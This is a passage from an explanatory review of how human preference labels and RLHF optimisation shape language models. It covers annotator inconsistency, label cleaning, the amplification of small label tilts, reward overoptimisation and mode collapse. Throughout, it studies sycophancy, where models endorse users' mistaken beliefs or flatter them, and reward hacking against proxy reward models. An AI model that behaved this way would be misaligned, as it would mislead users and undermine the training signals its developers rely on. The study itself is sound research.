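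Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing in different technical terms.

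In a large dataset, some of the inconsistencies in these pairs would average out and others would remain. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators rated the two more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, because people's reactions to the wording cancelled out. For the reactor requests, 24% rated the two that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More annotators would not remove this difference, because it reflects a shift that annotators shared.

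The difference is an error only if the prompts were equivalent, and one researcher alone judged that they were. The software questions are a debatable case because one says the weaknesses will not be exploited, while the other asks for detailed steps. Elsewhere in the same analysis, a stated protective purpose counts as a good reason to rate a prompt less harmful, and some annotators may have applied that rule here.

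Ghafouri and colleagues also compared ratings for four pairs of prompts in which one seemed clearly worse, such as a more graphic request for a story about animal cruelty. In 7.9% of these comparisons, the annotator rated the worse prompt at least 15 points less harmful than the other. Inattention or the lack of any real view seems the more likely explanation, though unusual values could account for a few of these ratings.

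All these results come from ratings of single items. Choosing between two answers is a more concrete task, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such choices reflect stable preferences. PluriHarms is also less directly relevant to RLHF because its annotators judged prompts rather than answers.

### Does filtering remove errors or unusual views?

An obvious remedy for unreliable annotators is to leave them out. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and, according to their summary, moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale.

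The researchers split annotators at the median level of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points. It would also remove half the workforce rather than a few careless people.

The reversed verdicts come from simulations in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent ones changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed it on 11. These counts show that the choice of annotators matters a good deal when few people judge each item, though the paper does not explain how they relate to the 18.6%.

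To decide whether the filter removes error, we need to know what it measures. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings

A low value means an annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, but those prompts can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a theme contains three dangerous requests and two innocent ones. One annotator rates all five at 90. Another rates the dangerous requests at 90 and the innocent ones at 20. The second annotator has a lower average (62 against 90) and a much higher variance within the theme, so the formula would tend to mark them as inconsistent, even though they judged each request on its merits and would give the same ratings a month later.

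This could produce the pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues found, in which less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). They interpret it as evidence that unstable annotators are more permissive. It may instead mean that permissive annotators make finer distinctions, in which case the filter would remove a legitimate view and leave a stricter one. Dividing by each annotator's usual variance adjusts for how widely they use the scale, but not for how finely they distinguish.

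Other results also complicate the case for filtering out inconsistent annotators. Age, politics, religion and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter probably does not exclude one obvious social group. It could still exclude people who share an outlook those measures miss. Inconsistency varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones, and most people's ratings were less scattered within themes than random selection would predict.

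Repeating items would distinguish between the two explanations, because an annotator with unusual but settled views would give the same answers twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether using this evidence to filter or weight annotators improves the resulting reward model. Repetition would not detect the habits described earlier, because someone who always picks the more agreeable answer would also answer consistently.

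### Human labels against a committee of reward models

Another way to look for errors is to compare the labels with an outside judge. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) does this for Anthropic's public preference data, which Sharma and colleagues also used. Yeh, Tao and colleagues took eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench and counted how many agreed with each human label.

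All eight committee members agreed with 37.1% of the labels, between one and three agreed with 18.7%, and none agreed with 7.1%. About a quarter of the labels therefore had little or no support. In one unsupported example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The annotator preferred a reply that suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed over one that recommended a bed and toys.

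The researchers then asked three new annotators to judge 160 of the pairs and explain their choices. Unlike the original annotators, they could rate both answers as good or both as bad. Their explanations pointed to six sources of unreliability.

When all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, 64% of the cases were clear mistakes. When the new annotators disagreed with one another, the main reasons were different thresholds for the same flaw (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions of taste (28%). For example, some preferred an immediate answer while others wanted the model to ask a follow-up question first, and the best suggestion for a day in San Diego depends on whether the visitor likes shopping. When the annotators thought both answers were bad, both contained harmful suggestions in 39% of cases and were wrong or irrelevant in 36%.

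The quarter of labels with little support is therefore not an error rate. Even if 64% of all the labels with no support were clear mistakes, they would make up only 4.5% of the dataset. When both answers are bad, the original annotators may have chosen based on a minor detail, so habits such as a liking for confident prose can have more influence. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option for this reason.

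Their method, source-aware cleaning, reverses the labels that no model supported, on the grounds that many are mistakes. From the harmlessness data, it removes the labels that only one to three models supported, because many of those pairs contain two bad answers. It keeps everything else, including disagreements over taste. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3-8B, an open model, on the original data and another on the cleaned data. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged the answers from the copy trained on cleaned data to be as good as or better than the other copy's 77% of the time.

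### Is the committee the better judge?

The new annotators' judgements are the best evidence in the committee's favour. The more models supported a label, the more often the annotators agreed with it, and they usually rejected the label when all eight models opposed it. But there were only 40 pairs at each level of support, and agreement among the new annotators was fair to moderate.

The votes of the committee's eight models are also not fully independent. At least five of the models had trained partly on the Anthropic data they were judging, and at least six had trained on another dataset, UltraFeedback, so they may share mistakes. The models were also weak on subtle cases. On RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, where guessing would score about 50%, their accuracy ranged from 50.7% to 76.8%.

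Preferences shared by people and reward models are the most serious obstacle to removing systematic error. If people prefer detailed answers and the reward models score them higher, the committee's scores will match the labels that reflect this preference. The scores will conflict with the label of a careful annotator who chose a short correct answer over a long wrong one, and cleaning could then reverse that correct label. The Claude 2 reward model preferred endorsements to bare corrections 95% of the time, which suggests that this could happen. Yeh and colleagues mention a correction for wordiness in only one of the eight models.

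GPT-4o, rather than people, compared the answers of the models trained on cleaned data in pairs, and a ninth reward model scored them. The average score rose from 5.30 to 7.32 after source-aware cleaning, but it was slightly higher, at 7.40, when the researchers simply reversed every label with little or no support. By this measure, considering the sources of unreliability added nothing. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on the test set from its own dataset, so the comparison partly shows that cleaned labels are easier to predict.

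Members of the same research group later tested cleaning more widely. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods on four datasets. One used a committee of six reward models and acted on any label that contradicted the majority. The table shows the average scores that a separate reward model gave to the resulting answers.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed labels removed | Disputed labels reversed |
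|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing disputed labels helped on all four datasets, but reversing them hurt on three. If the committee were usually right about which answer was better, reversing the labels it disputed should have helped too. Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed HelpSteer2 examples and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Some of the original labels were correct. The committee's disagreement with a label is therefore better evidence that the pair is unsuitable for training than that the annotator chose wrongly. Yeh and Li also point out that nobody can count the good labels that cleaning discards, because there is no set of labels known to be correct.

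### Could strain or fatigue change what annotators prefer?

An annotator's judgement might also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, but have not yet tested, that people under sustained stress come to prefer answers that acknowledge emotion at once, validate the user unconditionally and delay advice. The earlier calculation about labels collected under shifted conditions comes from this hypothesis.

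Psychological strain could affect annotators' labels in two ways. Annotators might move between comparing answers and reviewing violent or abusive material for the same contractor, and carry the strain from one job to the other. Or the prompts in preference work might themselves concern self-harm, abuse or crisis. Evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. There is little direct evidence about people who compare answers for RLHF, and none showing that strain has altered their labels.

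If the hypothesis is correct, annotators should prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing content. Models trained on their feedback should be most validating on prompts about trauma or loneliness and close to normal on neutral ones. Models trained with different groups of annotators should differ most on emotional prompts. Affected models should also offer more validation relative to advice, and respond to ambiguous safety prompts with support more often than with a standard refusal.

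Only the prediction about exposure concerns the annotators themselves, and testing it requires data that developers keep private. The other predictions could come true even if strain had no effect. For example, a rested annotator would also want more comfort in a reply to a grieving person than in a reply to a factual question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that a model's behaviour alone cannot establish that strain caused that behaviour.

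Their planned pilot would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, using five responses to each of 200 prompts from three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the new comparisons in that model's training, so the pilot would provide little evidence about human annotators even if it found the predicted style.

With records of annotator identities and timestamps, researchers could test more directly whether annotators' preferences drift after a run of distressing prompts. They would need to control for changes in topic, model and instructions, and for hours worked, because ordinary tiredness could also cause drift. A controlled experiment could compare people under neutral and stressful conditions, but deliberately distressing annotators would require ethical review.

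## How does optimisation turn a slight tilt into a strong habit?

Suppose annotators should split evenly between two kinds of answer but choose one kind 53% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this tilt adds only 0.12 to the reward difference. Yet a policy trained on that reward could go from giving the favoured kind of answer half of the time to giving it 77% or 92% of the time, depending on the KL coefficient τ. Shapira and colleagues derive the conditions under which optimisation enlarges such a tilt. They study sycophancy, but their central formula applies to any measurable feature of an answer.

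### How training changes a feature's share

As before, the best policy is proportional to the base policy times a weight, w = exp(r/τ). Let g be 1 for answers that have some feature and 0 for the rest. The trained policy's average of g is then E₀[g·w]/E₀[w], where E₀ is an average over the base policy's answers. Subtracting the base policy's own average gives

change in g = Cov₀(g, w) / E₀[w]

When answers with the feature tend to have above-average weights, the covariance is positive and the feature becomes more common, regardless of why those answers score well. If thorough answers open with a compliment more often than careless ones, rewarding thoroughness will also make compliments more common.

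For a feature found in a share p of the base policy's answers, the covariance reduces to a comparison of two averages. If m₁ is the average weight of answers with the feature and m₀ is the average weight of answers without it, then

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E₀[w]

In other words, training multiplies the feature's odds, p/(1 − p), by m₁/m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy shows the feature half the time, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. Shapira and colleagues infer that training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

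When optimisation is weak, w is roughly 1 + r/τ, and the share changes by roughly p(1 − p)Δ/τ. The reward gap Δ is the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of those without it. In this case, the share rises when Δ is positive and falls when it is negative.

Stronger optimisation gives more influence to the highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the tilt. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's mistake has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 3. Agreement then scores 0.97 higher on average. Starting from an even split, agreement rises to about 70% at τ = 1, but under the stronger optimisation of τ = 0.25 it falls to about 3%, because most answers are now the rare corrections with a reward of 3. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering answers could overturn a reward that favours corrections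 on average.

### A worked example

The figures of 77% and 92% are illustrative, not measured. They assume that rewards for answers with and without the feature follow the same distribution, apart from the offset of 0.12. In that case m₁/m₀ is exp(0.12/τ), whatever the shape of the distribution.

| KL coefficient τ | Odds multiplied by | Share after training, from 50% | Share after training, from 1% |
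|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 10% |

At τ = 1, a policy that starts out producing two answers equally often ends up producing the favoured one 53% of the time, the same share as in the labels. Any smaller τ pushes that share higher. The three runs in the Reddit summarisation project used values between 0.05 and 0.10, though the effect of a given τ changes if developers rescale the reward.

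The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Raising one feature's frequency from 50% to 77% takes a divergence of only 0.15, while the Reddit run at τ = 0.10 reached a divergence of 3.8 from its starting point. A policy can therefore acquire several such habits and still count as close to the base policy by this measure.

Doubling the offset has the same effect as halving τ. At τ = 0.1, the offset of 0.24 for the strongest features in Sharma and colleagues' analysis would therefore take a feature from 50% to 92%.

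Repeated training can compound the effect. Suppose each round starts from the previous round's policy, measures divergence from it and uses new labels with the same tilt. At τ = 0.1, a feature that starts in 1% of answers would reach about 3% after one round, 10% after two, 27% after three and 55% after four.

### Why best-of-N can move less

Best-of-N selection depends only on how answers rank, not on how far apart their rewards are. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a feature's average is

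N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. For large N, U^(N−1) is close to zero except for answers near the top of the ranking, so a feature spreads if those answers have it more often than the rest.

An offset of 0.12 has more effect when the rewards otherwise vary less. Suppose half of the base answers have the feature, and rewards follow a bell curve both with and without it. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 64 answers raises the feature's share from 50% to only about 57%, because other differences between answers usually decide which one is chosen. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the share reaches about 72%, and with no other variation, the chosen answer almost always has the feature.

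Much of the contrast with the 77% in the table comes from how hard each method optimises. With a standard deviation of 1, the exact solution at τ = 0.1 would diverge from the base policy by about 50, compared with 3.2 for the best of 64. Raising τ to about 0.4 reduces the divergence to 3.2 and gives the feature a share of about 58%, almost the same as under best-of-N.

Best-of-N also can't make an answer more than N times as likely as it was before. If a feature appears in 1% of answers, about half of all samples of 64 answers won't include it.

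### From labels to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the labels on mixed pairs, which contain one answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. If annotators choose the agreeing answer with probability P, the log-odds are log(P/(1 − P)). The mixed-pair statistic, B, is the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy.

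If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences exactly and labels are unlimited, the learned reward difference for every pair equals the log-odds that annotators prefer one response to the other. Averaging over mixed pairs then gives B = Δ, so the reward gap Δ favours agreement exactly when B is positive. Balancing the dataset politically doesn't remove B, because B measures a lean towards whatever the user believes. If annotators favoured agreement with left-wing users on some prompts and with right-wing users on others, the reward model would still learn to score agreement higher.

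Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when B is negative, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are such blatant flattery that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second. Their weighted average is −0.09, so the reward gap favours corrections.

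Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%, although the more extreme cases are almost impossible in practice. For it to happen when 95% of agreeing answers win 90% of their comparisons, the other 5% would have to lose at odds of more than a billion billion to one.

A negative average gap offers little protection either. In the example with a 54% win rate, training reduces agreement only if τ is above about 10. At τ = 0.1, the policy drops the blatant flattery but keeps the milder kind, and its agreement rises from 50% to about 98%. When optimisation is weak, the sign of the average gap indicates whether training will raise or lower agreement, but developers may use values of τ far too low for this to hold.

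The link between B and Δ also loosens when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers whose preferences run in a circle, where B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. They also prove a guarantee. If all the mixed-pair probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are off by ε on average, then

Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

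For probabilities between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees that a tilt of 0.12 will produce a positive gap only if the average error is below about 1.1 percentage points. With a larger error, the gap may still be positive.

### Do people favour answers to their own prompts that agree with them?

Annotators may favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also favour it because they hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person holds any belief the prompt sincerely expresses. They expect training on such labels to produce more sycophantic rewards and policies than training on other people's labels.

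Anthropic's annotators labelled replies to their own prompts and InstructGPT's mostly did not, but the two projects differ in so many other ways that comparing their models can't settle the question. A cleaner test would have the people who wrote the prompts and strangers label the same pairs of answers, then compare B for the two groups. Using strangers would help less if a misconception is widespread, because many of them would share it, or if the main cause is a taste for supportive replies.

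### Does the reward gap predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's doubts or mistaken beliefs to quiz questions. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user asks whether the model is sure of its answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct any mistake. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

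Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, though corrections scored higher on most. The proportion was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not reduce the problem.

These percentages could reflect style as well as agreement. An instruction to support the user may produce warmer or more confident prose, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts are also poor tests of accuracy. One is a question about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue, and no answer to it would be true or false.

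The researchers also tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a separate model that was not told to agree or correct. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured corrections, as the theory predicts.

Some of this match is expected, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the gap was measured on specially written answers and still carried over to another model's ordinary answers, which suggests that the average gap can be a workable guide in practice, despite the counterexamples.

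After PPO training, that second model was more sycophantic than before. This result is harder to interpret because the measured gap favoured corrections on most prompts. The gaps may have been larger on the prompts that favoured agreement, or the reward used in the PPO run may have had a different tilt. The experiments also start from finished reward models and don't measure B in human labels, so the evidence that annotators' preferences cause the gap comes from the theorem and from earlier studies of preference data.

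The theory assumes unlimited labels and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, but real training stops short of it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines more generally which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a method for measuring these pressures and tests it on several training pipelines.

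### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for the optimisation stage that requires the trained policy to agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does. Of the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

The solution subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. This multiplies the weights of those answers by exp(−λ/τ), so training now multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(−λ/τ) · m₁/m₀. Setting this factor to 1 gives

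λ = τ · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, because training would then reduce agreement anyway. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities of any two agreeing answers unchanged, and the same goes for any two corrections. It changes only the split between the groups, which is why no other policy that meets the condition is closer to the original solution.

In the worked example, log(m₁/m₀) is 0.12/τ, so the penalty is 0.12 at every τ and exactly cancels the offset. In general, the penalty depends on τ. In the example where agreement wins 54% of comparisons, the penalty needed at τ = 0.1 is about 0.39, even though the average gap is negative. A developer who subtracted only the average gap would therefore make the wrong correction.

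The penalty prevents sycophancy from growing but does not remove what is already there. If the base policy endorses half of its users' mistakes, the corrected policy will too. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. That version holds agreement steady on average, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

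To use the penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief through emphasis or omission. Training may still produce answers that the reward model scores highly and the detector misses. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, so its benefit in training is unknown. As evidence that a penalty can work, they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to score how sycophantic an answer is. They subtracted this score from the reward and used the result to pick the best of up to 32 answers (best-of-N selection).

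Papadatos and Freedman asked a model for feedback on 300 poems after the user had claimed to like or dislike each one. Selecting responses with the original reward widened the gap in positivity between the two cases, while selecting with the penalised reward narrowed it. They set the size of the penalty by a rule of thumb, making it vary three-quarters as much as the reward, and left the trade-off with other qualities to future work. The result shows that penalising a detected habit can reduce it, but not that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

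### How this differs from reward overoptimisation

Optimisation can also do harm when the labels are perfect, because the reward model learns them imperfectly. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

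The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

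A result from Shapira and colleagues explains the shape of the curve. As 1/τ increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. Average true quality therefore improves as long as the better answers among those the policy now gives still tend to score higher. It peaks when the covariance reaches zero and declines once the covariance is negative.

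Random error in the reward would not necessarily cause a decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise follow bell curves, some of the optimisation goes into raising the noise, but quality never falls. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps favouring length even when it no longer helps.

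More labels and larger reward models raised the gold score, and labelling the policy's new answers should help too. None of these measures would remove a bias that annotators share.

Gao and colleagues could not have detected such an offset. They used the same gold model to supply the labels and to judge the result, so the labels were correct by definition. They call this the main limitation of their work, because in practice labels can differ from what people really want. If a gold model favoured agreement, a policy that became more sycophantic would appear to be improving.

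### Newer measurements

The rise and fall also occurs with methods other than those of 2022. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in selection methods such as best-of-N. Overoptimisation can begin before training has gone through the data once.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given number of labels can take a policy. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

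√min(log M, K)

Once K, the distance from the base policy, exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving further from the base policy brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Extra labels help only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve.

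Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. √log M explained about 95 to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score, although for the smallest proxy a simple log M fitted about equally well. In one set of tests, they added noise that reversed a third of the labels, mostly on close pairs, and found the same pattern with a slightly looser fit. These errors were random, so the tests don't cover labels that are biased in one direction.

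Accuracy on a fixed set of labels is also a poor guide to how a reward model will perform during optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, some by reasoning before giving a verdict and others by answering at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on existing stories. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak score from the gold model.

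One policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point in training, a policy trained by an off-the-shelf judge, with no training on story preferences, had a rating of 542, even though the reasoning judge was better at judging existing stories. Raychev and colleagues can't say whether reasoning was the cause, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods.

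Their results also suggest that stronger optimisation is not always dangerous. With a judge that answered at once, reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The divergences were only about 0.06 and 0.9, so even the least restrained policy stayed fairly close to its starting point. When the reward is still a good guide, a strict KL penalty can limit real improvement.

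All these ratings depend on the gold model's preferences. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched 79% of held-out votes, but nobody checked its ratings of the trained policies' stories against human readers' judgements. In 80 comparisons, a different AI judge preferred the policies trained by judges that answered at once only 42 times, too close to an even split to confirm the gold model's ranking. A policy could also get a high gold rating despite an obvious habit. In one run, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage had the same opening line.

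## Why do trained models give such similar answers?

A policy that gives 94% of its stories the same opening line is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers even though many others would be as good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a chatbot that tells the same coffee joke five times in a row. They argue that annotators are partly responsible because people tend to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and more readily believe statements that are easy to process.

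### How a taste for the familiar narrows a model

Zhang and colleagues split the reward into an answer's real quality and its familiarity:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x) + ε(x)

The log-probability that the base policy gives an answer stands in for its familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. When α is positive, the more familiar of two equally good answers scores higher. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Putting this reward into the exact solution for the best policy gives

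π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r_true(x, y)/τ) · exp((α/τ) · log π₀(y | x))

The final factor is simply π₀(y | x) raised to the power α/τ, so

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/τ) · exp(r_true(x, y)/τ)

When answers are equally good, the quality term cancels out, so training raises each answer's base probability to the power 1 + α/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If α equals τ, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. If α is four times τ, the exponent is 5 and they become 0.88 and 0.12.

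The effect is stronger when one favourite competes with many rarer answers. Suppose the favourite joke has a base probability of 10% and ninety others have 1% each. Its probability rises to 53% at exponent 2 and to 99.9% at exponent 5, even though none of the other jokes is worse.

The formula uses the same model as the starting point for training and as the measure of what people find familiar. But RLHF usually starts from a model already trained on example answers, while what people find familiar is probably closer to ordinary text. If the two differ, typicality bias pulls the policy towards answers that resemble ordinary text, which may not be the answers the base policy is already most likely to produce.

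Preference training can also narrow a model's answers without any preference for familiar ones. Rewards are rarely exactly equal, and when τ is small, slight differences in reward make some answers much more likely than others. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the objective causes this collapse, whichever algorithm optimises it. Even if rewards were exactly equal, the best policy would keep the base policy's proportions, so rare answers would stay rare. They propose rescaling the rewards so that every kind of high-scoring answer receives substantial probability.

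### Do annotators prefer familiar text?

HelpSteer is a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how predictable each answer was to two pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model and found that raters tended to judge the more predictable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Each standard deviation of extra predictability multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47.

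These estimates can't be used directly in the exponent because they are based on the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. If two 100-token answers have averages that differ by 0.1, an α of 0.57 implies a reward difference of 0.057, so a rater would be almost equally likely to choose either. But the totals differ by 10, so using the same α in the formula would imply a reward difference of 5.7, or odds of about 300 to 1 in favour of the more probable answer.

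For answers of this length, the equivalent α in the formula is about 0.0057, so at τ = 0.1 the exponent is about 1.06 rather than 6.7. For a 20-token joke, the exponent is about 1.3. Even an exponent of 1.06 has some effect, because whole answers can differ so much in total log-probability. In the example, it multiplies the more familiar answer's odds by about 1.8.

This conversion works only for answers of equal length. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so a bias towards high totals would usually favour short answers, but annotators seem to prefer longer ones.

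Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more predictable one may be clearer or better organised, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. The regression also doesn't adjust for length, which could be related to both predictability and perceived helpfulness. In a second test, five pretrained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52 to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This test didn't control for quality at all, and one of the datasets was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people. There is good evidence of a link between familiarity and preference, but it is uncertain how much of that link is bias.

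### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. The user requests five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is a well-worn joke when the user requests one but a varied list when the user requests five. Asking for probabilities should ideally bring out the range of answers the model learned from ordinary text. The researchers prove that such a reply could reproduce that range, but this does not guarantee that a real model will do so.

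They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, generating 30 answers per prompt. The diversity score below measures how much the answers differ in meaning, using a model that turns text into numbers. A score of zero means that all the answers have the same meaning.

| Task | One answer at a time | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
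| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of answers with their probabilities, produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. Asking for a list accounted for about 60% of the gain for stories, two-thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. But when people rated the diversity of stories on a four-point scale, the plain list barely raised the score (from 2.74 to 2.76), while adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

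*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers, and found no consistent advantage. The probabilities that verbalized sampling asks for may matter more when the user wants answers in realistic proportions. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name a US state and compared its answers with how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. The divergence was 0.54 for single answers, 0.44 for a plain list and 0.14 for a list with probabilities, though they tested only one simple question.

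Verbalized sampling also shows that training can make a model's usual answers more alike without removing its ability to give varied ones. A pretrained 70-billion-parameter model had a diversity score of 22.5. After further training that included DPO, its score was 5.3 when researchers asked for one answer at a time, but about 15 with verbalized sampling. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that asking for several stories together made them more varied, but still less varied than those of pretrained models.

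None of this shows that typicality bias is the cause, because a prompt that draws out suppressed answers should help no matter which stage of training suppressed them.

### Diversity lost before preference training

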